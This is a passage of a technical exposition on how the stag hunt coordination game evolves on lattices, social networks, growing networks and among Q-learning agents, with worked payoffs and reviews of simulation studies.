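Suppose the running game starts from an even split on the lattice with eight neighbours. An average stag hunter has four stag neighbours and earns 1.4, while an average hare hunter earns 2.6. In a well-mixed population, everyone earns close to these averages and stag hunting dies out. On the lattice, some players earn much more than others. A stag hunter with five stag neighbours earns 3.05, and about 36 percent of stag hunters start with at least five.

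Stag hunters with few stag-hunting neighbours soon switch to hare. Those with many keep hunting stag and convert some of the hare hunters beside them. Both also happen on a random network, but what happens next depends on the newly converted player's neighbours.

On the eight-neighbour lattice, a player shares four neighbours with the player directly beside it and two with the player diagonal to it. On the triangular lattice, any two adjacent players share two neighbours. Adjacent players share no neighbours on the four-neighbour lattice and rarely share any on a large random network.

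Suppose 35 percent of the population hunts stag, and a stag hunter with six stag neighbours converts a hare hunter directly beside it. On the lattice, the convert's neighbours include the player it copied and four of that player's other neighbours, and three or four of those four probably hunt stag. If the remaining three neighbours are typical of the population, the convert has about 5.5 stag neighbours and earns about 3.8. On a random network, its neighbours are the player it copied and seven players from elsewhere, so it has about 3.5 stag neighbours and earns about 0.5. The average hare hunter earns about 1.8, so the convert on the lattice can go on to convert others, while the one on the random network will probably switch back.

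Roca and colleagues published snapshots of the game under the replicator rule, starting from an even split. Stag hunters first become fewer and gather in compact groups, which then grow until they fill the lattice. Under the copy-the-best rule, a lattice that starts with one third stag hunters also ends up with only stag hunters, in far fewer rounds.

### One border, two directions

Once compact groups have formed, the outcome depends on which way their borders move. Roca, Sánchez and Cuesta (2012) showed in *Individual strategy update and emergence of cooperation in social networks* that the choice between imitation and best response makes no difference to the final state of a stag hunt in a well-mixed population. On a lattice, the choice of update rule can reverse the result. One example is a straight border between stag and hare hunters in the running game, with eight neighbours per player.

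| Player at the border | Stag neighbours | Earns now | Would earn with the other action | Best response | Copying the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter | 5 | 3.05 | 3.25 | switches to hare | keeps hunting stag |
| Hare hunter | 3 | 1.95 | −0.25 | keeps hunting hare | switches to stag |

Under best response, hare advances by one row per round, as before, because a stag hunter at the border has five stag neighbours and needs six. Under copying the best, stag advances. The hare hunter at the border sees stag hunters who earn more than it does, partly because they have two more stag neighbours. The stag hunter at the border sees stag hunters in the row behind it who earn 8, so it keeps hunting stag.

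The replicator rule moves the border the same way but much more slowly. A hare hunter at the border looks at a stag hunter with probability 3/8. It then copies that player with probability 1/12, which is the payoff difference of 1.1 divided by 13.2, the largest possible difference in this game. It therefore switches with probability 1/32 per round. No stag hunter switches while the border is straight, because all the hare hunters it can see earn less. But a hare hunter who switches before the players beside it has only three stag neighbours and earns −0.25, so it may soon switch back.

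### When a border advances

When players copy the best, the border calculation shows that stag advances on the eight-neighbour lattice if 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P. With R = 1 and P = 0, the condition is T − S < 5/3. Hauert had already derived this boundary in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), and Roca and colleagues found it in their results. The table compares the deciding payoffs on the three lattices. With four neighbours, straight borders advance in both worked examples, so the corners of a stag block limit its growth.

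| Lattice | Condition for stag to advance | Running game, stag against hare | Safe-hare game, stag against hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 neighbours, corner of a block | T < 2 + 2S | 0.70 against 0.65 | 40 against 52 |
| 6 neighbours, straight border | T − S < 2 | 2.70 against 1.30 | 80 against 78 |
| 8 neighbours, straight border | T − S < 5/3 | 3.05 against 1.95 | 100 against 104 |

The running game meets all three conditions, though it barely meets the one for four neighbours. The safe-hare game, where T − S is about 1.86 in the same units, meets only the condition for six neighbours. Both games have a q* of 0.65, so the risk threshold alone is not enough to predict what imitators will do. A hare hunter at the border earns little in the running game, because most of its neighbours also hunt hare, but in the safe-hare game it earns the full value of a hare from every neighbour.

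All stag hunts on Roca and colleagues' grid meet the condition for six neighbours, and about 94 percent meet the condition for eight. The safe-hare game lies outside the grid, which stops at S = −1.

In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) examined the eight-neighbour border for a prisoner's dilemma with S = P = 0, where the condition becomes T < 5/3. On a 100 by 100 lattice, the share of cooperators, averaged over 1,000 runs of 100 rounds, was 43 percent at T = 1.60, 21 percent at 1.65 and 0.02 percent at 1.67. On random networks with eight neighbours, the share had already fallen to 19 percent at T = 1.45.

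The groups that survived at high T were rectangles of at least three by three on the lattice, but mostly stars of one cooperator and its eight neighbours on the random networks. The centre of a star earns 8, so its neighbours keep copying it. But if those neighbours have no other cooperators around them, they earn too little for anyone outside the star to copy them. A star can therefore last without spreading, even in games where a rectangle on a lattice would grow.

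In the safe-hare game, a stag rectangle neither shrinks nor grows, like the rectangles above T = 5/3. But two rectangles can merge. If two three-by-three blocks lie side by side, one a row lower than the other, a stag hunter at the inner corner has seven stag neighbours. It earns 140, and the one hare hunter beside it earns 104 and copies it. The gap fills in this way until the two blocks form a single rectangle. Whether stag takes over in this game therefore depends on how many blocks survive the first rounds and how close together they are, whereas one isolated block is enough in the running game.

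### The direction of a border with four neighbours

The four-neighbour lattice helps stag less partly because of clustering and partly because of the geometry of its borders. In the running game, a stag hunter at a straight border has three stag neighbours and earns 2.35, while the hare hunter facing it earns 0.65. At a diagonal border, players on both sides have two stag neighbours, so the stag hunter earns 0.70 and the hare hunter 1.30. If players compare themselves with one random neighbour, stag tends to advance across straight borders and retreat from diagonal ones. With eight neighbours, the stag hunter earns 3.05 and the hare hunter 1.95 at both kinds of border, so stag has the advantage at both.

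The lecture notes *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* report this effect in simulations of another coordination game on a lattice with four neighbours. For some payoffs, horizontal and vertical borders moved in one direction and diagonal borders in the other. Islands of either action then shrank, and the action that formed the connected region around them won. The winner depended on the starting mix and on chance in the early rounds. In the notes' low-noise simulations of stag hunts, the population also ended up all stag in some runs and all hare in others.

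The diagonal pattern can also mislead. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (Aydogmus, 2026) studied copying the best on the four-neighbour lattice. It took T − S = 1 as the line between growing and shrinking stag groups when 20 percent of players start with stag. The line comes from a pattern of alternating stripes, where every player has two stag neighbours. By this test, stag groups should shrink in the running game. But an isolated two-by-two stag block grows, because each of its members earns 0.70 and each hare hunter beside it earns 0.65. In a random starting pattern, other nearby stag hunters can raise the hare hunters' payoffs and destroy the block before it grows.

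Aydogmus also tested how sensitive the outcome is to small changes by running two copies of a population that differed in a few players' starting actions. In many stag hunts the difference grew at first but later disappeared. Differences lasted only in games with T above 4/3, which are not stag hunts.

### Rewired links, timing and the strength of payoffs

Real networks are less regular than lattices, so Roca and colleagues rewired each link of their lattices with a probability of 1 percent, keeping everyone's number of neighbours the same. This produced a small-world network in which most neighbours are still linked to each other. The final shares of stag hunters were almost identical to those on the intact lattices under all four rules they compared. The population reached these shares faster, which Roca and colleagues attribute to long links that spread stag hunting to distant parts of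 the network. Under best response, by contrast, enough long links can delay the takeover by the risk-dominant action.

The effect of revision timing had been controversial. In 1993 Huberman and Glance showed that in one game, cooperators survived on a lattice when everyone revised at once but disappeared when players revised one at a time. Roca and colleagues repeated all their simulations with one random player revising at a time. The results hardly changed under the replicator and multiple replicator rules, and changed somewhat under the Moran rule. Under copying the best, the only important differences were in a small group of snowdrift games with T above 5/3, including the game Huberman and Glance had used. The order of revision therefore matters little for stag hunts when players imitate.

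How strongly payoffs influence copying, which the Fermi rule sets with a number β, matters more. For the payoff difference of 1.1 at the running game's border, a hare hunter who looks at a stag hunter copies it almost certainly at β = 10, with probability 0.75 at β = 1 and with probability 0.53 at β = 0.1. At β = 10, lattices helped stag hunting about as much as under the replicator rule. At lower values the effect shrank and the results moved closer to those of a well-mixed population, as the weak-selection formulas predict. Roca and colleagues explain that players then copy each other almost regardless of payoffs, so local gains in stag hunting spread out before they can benefit the group that produced them.

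Similar arithmetic shows why the Moran rule has a weak effect. Because payoffs can be negative, the rule first adds a constant to them, which is 5.2 in the running game with eight neighbours. The payoffs at a straight border become 8.25 for stag hunters and 7.15 for hare hunters, so the relative difference is small. In each round, a hare hunter at the border has a 40 percent chance of switching to stag, and a stag hunter has a 25 percent chance of switching to hare. Stag keeps an advantage, but the border quickly becomes ragged and the compact groups that stag hunters depend on tend to break up.

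### How long a simulation has to run

Some years earlier, Hauert had simulated the same kinds of games on lattices of 51 by 51 players, with three imitation rules and with 20 or 80 percent cooperators at the start. He reported that his conclusions were robust and that it made little difference whether players revised their strategies together or one at a time. Roca and colleagues largely confirm the result about timing. But they reject the wider claim that lattices promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because in their simulations the benefit nearly vanished unless players copied their most successful neighbour. Hauert had also noted that more randomness in the players' choices brought the results closer to those of a well-mixed population.

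The two studies disagree on whether a lattice's effect in stag hunts depends on the starting share of stag. Under rules with an element of chance, Hauert found that lattices reduced the effect of the starting share. Compared with a well-mixed population, stag won in more games when it started at 20 percent but in fewer when it started at 80 percent. Roca and colleagues started with one third, one half and two thirds stag, and found that the lattice helped stag in all three cases.

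Roca and colleagues blame the length of Hauert's runs. He let each population settle for 24 generations and then averaged over another 24. An action needs at least 25 generations to cross a lattice of this size, so he reasoned that a short run would show what happens on a lattice of any size. They reply that stag groups often need a long time to fill the lattice, and that populations of this size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle. Their own runs lasted 10,000.

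The speed at which borders move supports them. At a rate of 1/32 per round, a border under the replicator rule moves only a row or two in 48 rounds. Under copying the best, it moves one row per round, so Hauert's runs were long enough for that rule, and the two studies agree on the line T − S = 5/3 under it.

Short runs could also produce the levelling out that Hauert reported. He warned that his method tends to overestimate the share of the less common action. If a population starts with 80 percent stag and the run ends too early, some hare hunters who would eventually have disappeared remain, so the lattice seems to have hurt stag. With 20 percent stag at the start, the leftover stag hunters make the lattice seem to have helped. Levelling out may still be real when payoffs have little influence, because pairwise comparison then moves thresholds away from one half, as Ohtsuki and Nowak's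 formula shows. Roca and colleagues also did not test a start as high as 80 percent.

In both studies, the starting share of stag hunters matters under rules with an element of chance. It matters much less under copying the best, where Roca and colleagues found the same boundary between all stag and all hare for starts with one third, one half and two thirds stag. On the eight-neighbour lattice, a two-by-three block of stag hunters is enough to start the takeover when T − S is below 5/3. A lattice of 10,000 players that starts with one third stag contains about 27 such blocks on average.

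The effect of the starting state can also change if the payoffs depend on how many players hunt stag. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) uses ordinary payoffs when everyone hunts stag, swaps the payoffs of stag and hare when everyone hunts hare, and blends the two in between. In a well-mixed population with q* = 0.65, stag takes over from any start above 65 percent stag, as usual. From a lower start, the population settles at half stag and half hare instead of all hare. The paper's lattice simulations agreed with the well-mixed predictions. The game is no longer a plain stag hunt, because stag becomes the better choice when almost nobody hunts it.

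### Skyrms's lattice and the value of a hare

In his 2001 address, Skyrms took Ellison's ring as a sign that a small group could quickly slide from stag to hare hunting. Skyrms (2003), in the book chapter *Stag Hunt with Neighbors*, found a more hopeful result on a lattice where each player had eight neighbours and copied the most successful player nearby. According to Zollman's *Talking to Neighbors*, stag took over from 99 percent of the random starting patterns that Skyrms tried. Both the network and the update rule differ from Ellison's, so the contrast does not show that a second dimension helps stag. The border calculation above suggests that the update rule is responsible, because hare advances on the same lattice under best response in the running game.

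Zollman also calculated that, if a hare has a fixed value and a failed hunt yields nothing, a three-by-three block of stag hunters spreads through a population of hare hunters only when a hare is worth less than 5/8 of a shared stag. In the safe-hare game it is worth 0.65, just above this limit. The limit disappears if players can copy any of the nearest 24 players instead of the nearest eight, as it does on a ring when players can see beyond those they interact with.

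From a random start, stag hunting can prevail with a more valuable hare. Zollman ran 10,000 simulations on a 100 by 100 lattice where players could send each other one of two signals before choosing. When a shared stag was worth twice as much as a hare, an average of more than 99.9 percent of players hunted stag at the end. The average fell as the value of a hare rose, but it stayed above 96 percent until a hare was worth 7/8 of a stag. Ille's condition 7R + S > 8P gives the same limit when S is zero. Above that limit, hare hunters at the corners of a rectangular block no longer switch to stag.

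The signals mattered most in a population that had already settled on hare. Without them, at least six neighbouring players must switch to stag at the same time for stag hunting to take over, as in Roca and colleagues' two-by-three block. With signals, two separate mistakes are enough. Suppose all the hare hunters send the same signal, and one player starts to send the other signal and to hunt stag only with players who also send it. None of its neighbours do, so it keeps hunting hare and loses nothing. If a neighbour later makes the same change, the two hunt stag together while still hunting hare with everyone else. They now earn more than the players around them, who copy them, and stag hunting spreads through the lattice without any player risking a failed hunt.

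## Simulations on irregular and changing networks

Every player on a lattice has the same number of neighbours, and so the same number of chances to earn. In social networks, most people have a few links, while a small number of people, called hubs, may have dozens or hundreds. If payoffs add up over neighbours, a hub can earn far more than anyone around it, and players who copy successful neighbours will tend to copy hubs. A best responder ignores other players' earnings, but its number of neighbours still determines how many of them must hunt stag before it does too.

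### How a hub spreads stag

Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, half of whom hunt stag. In the running game it earns 8.75 if it hunts stag and 16.25 if it hunts hare. A player with four neighbours, two of them stag hunters, earns 0.70 or 1.30. The hub's neighbours therefore tend to copy it whichever animal it hunts, and their copying then changes the hub's own payoff.

| Neighbours who hunt the same as the hub | Stag hub, running game | Hare hub, running game | Stag hub, safe-hare game | Hare hub, safe-hare game |
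|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 8.75 | 16.25 | 500 | 650 |
| 80 percent | 33.5 | 6.5 | 800 | 650 |
| 100 percent | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 650 |

In the running game, a stag hub earns more as its neighbours copy it, while a hare hub earns less because the neighbours who copy it stop hunting stag. If the two hubs are linked, the hare hub soon has a neighbour that earns much more than it does. In the safe-hare game, the hare hub's income never falls, and a stag hub of the same size earns more only when over 65 percent of the stag hub's neighbours hunt stag.

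Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, simulated 10,000 players with four neighbours on average. Half of the players started with stag, and they copied each other by the replicator rule, comparing total payoffs. With R = 1 and P = 0, a well-mixed population ends up all stag when T − S is below 1 and all hare when it is above 1. On a random network with modest differences in the number of neighbours, stag also survived in some games where T − S was above 1.

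Stag survived further beyond the line on scale-free networks, where the share of players with k neighbours falls as a power of k, so a few players have very many. Santos and colleagues built these networks with the Barabási–Albert method, which adds players one at a time and tends to link each newcomer to players who already have many links. The oldest players become hubs and are often linked to each other. In some stag hunts, stag eliminated hare on these networks but only coexisted with it when the links were shuffled at random without changing anyone's number of neighbours, so the links between hubs account for that part of the gain.

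Santos and colleagues show the gain on maps of the payoffs but give no figure for its size. *Coordination and growth* (Starnini, Sánchez and colleagues, 2011) describes the gain as quite small for stag hunts and confined to games with T near 1 and S near 0. Hubs increased cooperation much more in the snowdrift game, where the obstacle is greed. They are less effective against the loss from a failed hunt, which is the only obstacle in a stag hunt. The long links in these networks also break up the compact groups that protect stag hunters on a lattice.

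Hubs can create a threshold for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, although the game itself has none. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) found in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* that the population as a whole faces a coordination problem when players have unequal numbers of neighbours, whereas cooperators and defectors coexist when all players have the same number.

### Adding payoffs or averaging them

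The hub's advantage disappears if players compare average payoffs. In the running game, a hub that hunts stag averages 0.175 per meeting when half its neighbours also hunt stag, the same as a stag hunter with four neighbours, two of whom hunt stag.

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) uses a rule with much the same effect. A random player and one of its neighbours each play one game with a random neighbour, and the first player then copies the second with a probability that rises with the difference between the two results. These simulations also had 10,000 players, half of whom started with stag, but the networks ranked in the opposite order. Stag did best on random regular networks and worst on scale-free ones, with networks of intermediate inequality in between.

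Their stag hunt has payoffs R = 2 − ρ, S = 1/2 − ρ, T = 1/2 and P = 0, where ρ is the cost of cooperating relative to its benefit. Its threshold q* is ρ − 1/2. On all three kinds of network, stag prevailed roughly when

q* < 1/2 + 1/(k − 1),

where k is the average number of neighbours. With q* = 0.65, this allows up to seven neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak's weak-selection formula for pairwise comparison gives no such gain from an even start, but payoffs had more influence here.

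The two studies also used different copying rules and schedules. But Iyer and Killingback got essentially the same results with a rule like the one Santos and colleagues used, and Santos and colleagues found no qualitative change when players revised one at a time. The difference in how the studies counted payoffs is therefore the most likely reason for the reversal. Links between hubs helped stag in both studies. Iyer and Killingback found more cooperation on scale-free networks where well-connected players tended to be linked to each other, and they found that clustering had almost no effect.

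### Which networks let an action spread

Under best response, hubs are hard to convert to stag. In the running game, a hub with 50 neighbours hunts stag only if at least 33 of them do. López-Pintado (2006), in *Contagion and coordination in random networks*, calculated how the mix of well-connected and poorly connected players affects the spread of an action from a very small group.

Suppose players adopt an action when more than a share q of their neighbours use it. While the action is rare, a player with a neighbour using it usually has only one, so only players with fewer than 1/q neighbours adopt it. Let P(k) be the share of players with k neighbours. A random link leads to a player with k neighbours with probability proportional to k × P(k), and if that player adopts the action, they expose k neighbours in turn. The action therefore spreads if the sum of k² × P(k) over all k below 1/q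 exceeds the average number of neighbours. The calculation ignores any tendency of neighbours to act alike.

If everyone has k neighbours, the contagion threshold is 1/k, as on Morris's branching tree. Differences in the number of neighbours can raise or lower the threshold, even if the average stays at eight.

| Number of neighbours | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Everyone has 8 | 1/8 |
| Half have 5, half have 11 | 1/5 |
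| Half have 3, half have 13 | 1/13 |

Players with five neighbours adopt the action early and have enough links to pass it on among themselves. Players with three adopt it even more readily, but too few of their links lead to others like them, so the action spreads only if players with 13 neighbours adopt it too. López-Pintado concluded that moderate inequality in the number of neighbours is best for spreading an action.

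López-Pintado's simulations supported this. Each network had 1,000 players with nine neighbours on average, and a player's best response was to adopt an action if more than one sixth of their neighbours had. About 1 percent of players started with the action, and players then best-responded one at a time. Averaged over 100 runs, the action spread significantly on a network with moderate inequality in the number of neighbours, but not on a regular or a scale-free one.

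On a Barabási–Albert network with four neighbours on average, neither action in the running game can spread from a few players. Hare needs 35 percent of a player's neighbours, so a single hare neighbour is enough only for players with two neighbours. These players make up half of the population and contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the sum, which must exceed 4 for hare to spread. Stag needs 65 percent, so a single stag neighbour is enough only for players with one neighbour, and this network has no such players. The share of players who start with each action should therefore matter a great deal.

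### Communities with different conventions

Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, simulated coordination on four networks of about 1,000 players, with about six neighbours per player. Players best-responded one at a time, either without mistakes or with a 2 percent chance of error. Two of the networks were standard models, one random and one scale-free. The third consisted of 1,024 researchers in genetic programming, linked if they had written a paper together. The fourth was an artificial network designed to resemble such social networks, with high clustering and distinct communities, meaning groups with many links inside and few to the outside.

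On the random and scale-free networks, nearly every run that started with equal shares of stag and hare ended with all stag or all hare. When stag started at 5 percent, it won only in games with low T and S close to zero. When hare started at 5 percent, the pattern was reversed, so stag kept the whole population in many games where hare is risk-dominant. Errors made little difference when the shares started equal, but they widened the range of games in which stag took over from 5 percent.

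In the long-run theory, the risk-dominant action should win, but only if the process runs long enough. In these simulations each player revised about 5,500 times. In the running game, a player with six neighbours prefers hare only if at least three of them hunt hare. If everyone intends to hunt stag but 2 percent hunt hare by mistake at any moment, the chance that a given player has at least three such neighbours is about 0.015 percent. Among 1,000 players, most of the time nobody has enough hare neighbours to switch. Montanari and Saberi's result also implies a long wait, which on a random network grows exponentially with the population. The simulations therefore show how a population behaves before it reaches the long run, and do not contradict the theory.

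On the two social networks, by contrast, many runs without errors ended with some communities hunting stag and others hare. Tomassini and Pestelacci found the same pattern in a simpler game where players only needed to match each other's choice. When the payoff for matching was 0.55 on one option and 0.45 on the other, about 83 percent of players settled on the better option, and the worse one persisted in certain communities.

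Morris's cohesion condition explains why. In the running game, each member of a stag community needs 65 percent of its neighbours inside the community, but a member of a hare community needs only 35 percent, so a hare community can survive with more links to outsiders. Tomassini and Pestelacci conclude that community structure favours the efficient outcome, but it also protects hare hunters in games where stag should win. With a 2 percent error rate, most runs on the social networks ended with a single action, because errors keep occurring and a few of them can convert a small community.

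People may not respond to communities the way simulated players do. In the laboratory experiments of *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013), groups reached the efficient outcome no more often on a highly clustered network than on a random one.

### Dead ends in real networks

Mixtures of stag and hare hunters can also persist among players who copy. In *Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks*, Roca, Lozano and colleagues (2010) simulated the game on two real networks, starting with half the players hunting stag. One network linked people at a Spanish university who had emailed each other, and the other linked users of the encryption program PGP who had vouched for each other's identity. Players added up their payoffs and either copied their best-earning neighbour or used the replicator rule.

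On the email network, nearly every stag hunt ended with all players choosing the same action. On the PGP network, stag and hare coexisted in a wide range of games under both rules. The mixture persisted in longer runs, and separate runs of the same game ended in similar mixtures.

Roca and colleagues traced this to what they call topological traps. Take a stag hunter with k neighbours, all of them stag hunters except one. That one hunts hare, and so do all its other neighbours. The stag hunter earns k − 1 + S and the hare hunter earns T, so stag can cross the link only if

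k > T − S + 1.

In the running game the right-hand side is 2.3, so a stag hunter with three neighbours can convert the hare hunter, but one with two can't. Stag hunting therefore spreads more easily from well-connected players to poorly connected ones than the reverse.

A chain of players attached to a large group of stag hunters can stop stag from spreading. When T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, the first player in the chain copies the group and hunts stag, but earns only 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The second hunts hare and earns 0.65 from the first, so it has no reason to copy it. If the chain forks after the first player, that player faces two hare hunters and earns −0.30. For games with S = −T, a simple chain stops stag when T is above 1/2, a two-way fork when T is above 1/3 and a three-way fork when T is above 1/4. A well-mixed population that starts half stag and half hare would still reach all stag at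 any T below 1/2. Because chains and forks block stag at different values of T, the share of stag hunters in the network falls gradually as T rises.

A second route into the chain could let stag get round the obstacle. Such routes are scarce in the PGP network, where far more players sit on branches that can be reached only one way. Roca and colleagues tested this explanation by rewiring the PGP network while keeping everyone's number of neighbours, and the mixtures vanished. They almost vanished when the rewiring also preserved how often players with given numbers of neighbours were linked, but remained when it preserved this pattern among connected groups of three. Rewiring only the players who had a better-connected neighbour removed the mixtures, while rewiring only the others had little effect.

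Clustering did not cause the coordination failures. They were strong in Barabási–Albert networks with an average of two neighbours, which have no loops and therefore no clustering. They disappeared when the average was four or eight.

The five studies used different rules and starting shares, so only differences within a row of this table can be attributed to the network.

| Study | Players | Update rule | Starting share | Effect of the network |
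|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | 10,000 | Copying, total payoffs | Half stag | Stag gains most on scale-free networks with linked hubs |
| Iyer and Killingback | 10,000 | Copying, one meeting each | Half stag | Stag gains most on random regular networks |
| López-Pintado | 1,000 | Best response | 1 percent use the new action | It spreads only with moderate inequality |
| Tomassini and Pestelacci | About 1,000 | Best response, 0 or 2 percent errors | From 0 to 100 percent stag | Without errors, mixtures last on social networks |
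| Roca and colleagues | Two real networks | Copying, total payoffs | Half stag | Mixtures last on the PGP network |

### Learning whom to visit

A stag hunter surrounded by hare hunters does better if it can find other partners. In Skyrms and Pemantle's *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, each player visits one other player per round. It gives every other player a weight, starting at 1, and visits each with probability proportional to its weight. After a visit, host and visitor each add their payoff to the weight they give the other. Two stag hunters earn 1 each, a stag hunter with a hare hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter always earns 0.75. The threshold q* is therefore 0.75.

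Suppose first that nobody switches between stag and hare. A stag hunter's visits add to its weights only when they are to other stag hunters, so it increasingly visits them. A hare hunter earns 0.75 from any visit, so it has no such reason to prefer other hare hunters. But stag hunters stop visiting it, while other hare hunters keep coming, and each of their visits raises the weights the two hunters give to visiting each other. Skyrms and Pemantle proved that in the limit stag hunters visit only stag hunters and hare hunters visit only hare hunters.

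This sorting raises the share of stag hunters that a stag hunter meets, but it doesn't change q*. With five stag hunters among ten players who meet at random, a stag hunter's partner hunts stag 4 times in 9, so stag earns 0.44 on average, less than hare does. After the sorting, stag earns 1.

The outcome then depends on whether players sort themselves before they change their actions. Skyrms and Pemantle ran simulations of 1,000 rounds in which players occasionally switched to whichever type had done better in the previous round. They don't report the starting mix of stag and hare hunters. With a switching probability of 0.1, everyone ended up hunting stag in 22 percent of runs and hare in the other 78 percent. With a probability of 0.01, everyone ended up hunting stag in 71 percent of runs. When the weights started at 1,000 instead of 1, so that each payoff barely changed them, this happened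 in fewer than 1 percent of runs at either probability.

Stag hunters can find each other quickly. In Pemantle and Skyrms, *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, players hunt in threes. A stag hunter earns 4 if both companions hunt stag and nothing otherwise, while a hare hunter always earns 3. Players choose companions according to weights that fade, so old experiences count for less. The simulations had six stag hunters and six hare hunters, who never switched strategy. When the weights lost between 10 and 50 percent per round, a stag hunter's chance of choosing a hare hunter always fell below half a percent within 50 rounds. When they lost only 0.1 percent, this took 200 rounds.

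Fast forgetting made the hare hunters' sorting less reliable. When weights halved each round, at least one hare hunter was still seeking out a stag hunter after 10,000 rounds in 384 of 1,000 runs. This never happened when weights fell by 10 percent each round.

The ability to change links may matter most where players have many of them. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) let players adjust their links as well as their strategies. They found that on unequal networks with many links per player, cooperation survived only if the links could change.

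### Choosing a place

Moving is a cruder way of choosing partners, because a player who moves gets everyone at the new location as a partner. Skyrms and Pemantle mention earlier models in which players move about a fixed network but never change their strategies. These models can show who ends up next to whom, but not whether stag spreads as a result.

In Skyrms and Pemantle's visiting model, the outcome depends on how quickly players change partners relative to how quickly they change actions. This relative speed doesn't matter in Ely's island model, because players choose a place and an action together. Anwar limits the number of players on each island, but a host in the visiting model can receive any number of visits in a round.

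### Networks that grow around successful players

A network can also change because newcomers choose successful partners. Starnini and colleagues started with four linked players, two hunting stag and two hare, and added others until there were 2,000. Each newcomer was equally likely to hunt stag or hare and formed two links, favouring players with high total payoffs. Ten newcomers arrived per round of play, and players copied each other by the replicator rule. The payoffs were R = 1, S = −r, T = r and P = 0, which gives the running game at r = 0.65.

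When r was small, the network became scale-free. A stag hunter who attracts enough links keeps hunting stag and earns more as its neighbours copy it, which attracts more newcomers. A group of hare hunters earns nothing from its own members and stops attracting links. Near the value of r where the outcome switches from all stag to all hare, stag hunters always occupied the hubs. After growth stopped, the population settled on a single action, and it reached all stag at only slightly higher values of r than on ordinary scale-free networks.

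Starnini and colleagues then added 1 to every payoff, which leaves q* unchanged. Santos and colleagues had noted that adding a constant does not affect their copying rule, but this holds only if everyone has the same number of neighbours. A player with k neighbours gains k, so the income gap between a hub with 50 neighbours and a player with two grows by 48. Players with few links therefore become more likely to copy hubs, whether the hubs hunt stag or hare.

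A hare hub surrounded by hare hunters now earned 50 instead of nothing, so it could attract newcomers as well as a stag hub could. Stag hubs and hare hubs both grew but were rarely linked to each other, and neither could convert the other's followers. Over a wide range of r, the population stayed mixed even after the network stopped growing, and more players hunted stag than on fixed networks.

The first few players also had a lasting influence. With the original payoffs, starting with ten stag hunters led the whole population to hunt stag even when r was close to 1. When the network grew by one player per round or more slowly, the group settled on one action early, and later arrivals adopted it.

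## Learning agents fixed on a network

A player who copies successful neighbours has to see what they earned, but animals, people and computer programs often know only their own rewards. They learn by trying actions and tracking the results, and researchers usually model such a player as a Q-learner. On a network, Q-learners resemble best responders more than imitators, but the noise in their learning can lead them to stag in games where best response leads to hare.

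### How a Q-learner revises its choice

A Q-learner in a stag hunt keeps two running estimates, one of what stag earns it and one of what hare earns it. Most of the time it hunts the animal with the higher estimate. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks one of the two at random. After each meeting it adjusts the estimate for the action it has just used:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

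The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the estimate. Suppose three of a player's four neighbours hunt stag in the running game, so stag earns 0.59 per meeting on average and hare 0.49. If the player's estimate for stag is 0.20 and α is 0.1, one round of hunting stag raises it to 0.24. Patient learners also add the expected value of later rounds to the reward, but in a game with one state this amount is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice.

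In the long run, the learner compares what stag and hare earn against its own neighbours, as a best responder does. The neighbours also explore, however. If a share q of them prefer stag, a share (1 − ε)q + ε/2 of their choices are stag, so stag pays when

q ≥ (q* − ε/2) / (1 − ε).

When agents explore 10 percent of the time, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.65 to 0.667. When they explore more than 70 percent of the time, no share of neighbours favouring stag is enough to make stag the better choice. Exploration lowers thresholds that start below one half.

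If learners are patient enough to form accurate estimates, hare should advance across a straight border on the eight-neighbour lattice, as it does under best response.

### Lucky samples

Reward estimates from a few meetings can be badly wrong. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this matters for learners that average the rewards for each action over a batch of B meetings before each update. The random error in an update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B.

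Suppose two learners in the running game both prefer hare and explore 10 percent of the time. Each tries stag in 5 percent of meetings and usually meets a hare hunter, so its estimate for stag settles near −0.57, compared with 0.03 for hare. Occasionally both try stag at once and earn 1. If that is a learner's only stag hunt in the batch, its estimate for stag rises to −0.41, and five such batches in a row would raise it above the estimate for hare. In a large batch, the learner's many failed stag hunts outweigh the successful one.

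Geng and colleagues simulated this with payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, using learners that initially preferred hare. Learners with smaller batches switched to stag sooner, while those with large batches stayed with hare. The expected wait for a switch grows exponentially with the batch size B, much as it grows with the number of players when a well-mixed population needs simultaneous mistakes to switch.

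### Which action the noise favours

Learners can also slip back from stag to hare, so the long-run outcome depends on which switch is more likely. Near all hare, the uncertain estimate is the one for stag, which the learner rarely tries. Its reward is either R or S, so the noise is proportional to R − S. Near all stag, the uncertain estimate is the one for hare, and the noise is proportional to T − P. Geng and colleagues divide the payoff advantage of each action by the noise around it. When exploration is rare, stag prevails if

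(R − T)(R − S) > (P − S)(T − P).

In the running game, the left side is 0.35 × 1.65 = 0.58 and the right side is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, so stag prevails even though hare is risk-dominant.

In their main text, Geng and colleagues state that learners spend more time hunting stag if stag is risk-dominant. This is sufficient but not necessary. Risk dominance means that R − T exceeds P − S, and in a stag hunt R − S always exceeds T − P, so the inequality then holds automatically. It can also be written as a limit on the risk threshold:

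q* < (R − S) / (R − S + T − P).

The limit is always above one half, and it is 0.717 in the running game. For games with R = 1, P = 0 and S = −T, learners favour stag up to T = 0.707, while risk dominance favours it only up to T = 0.5.

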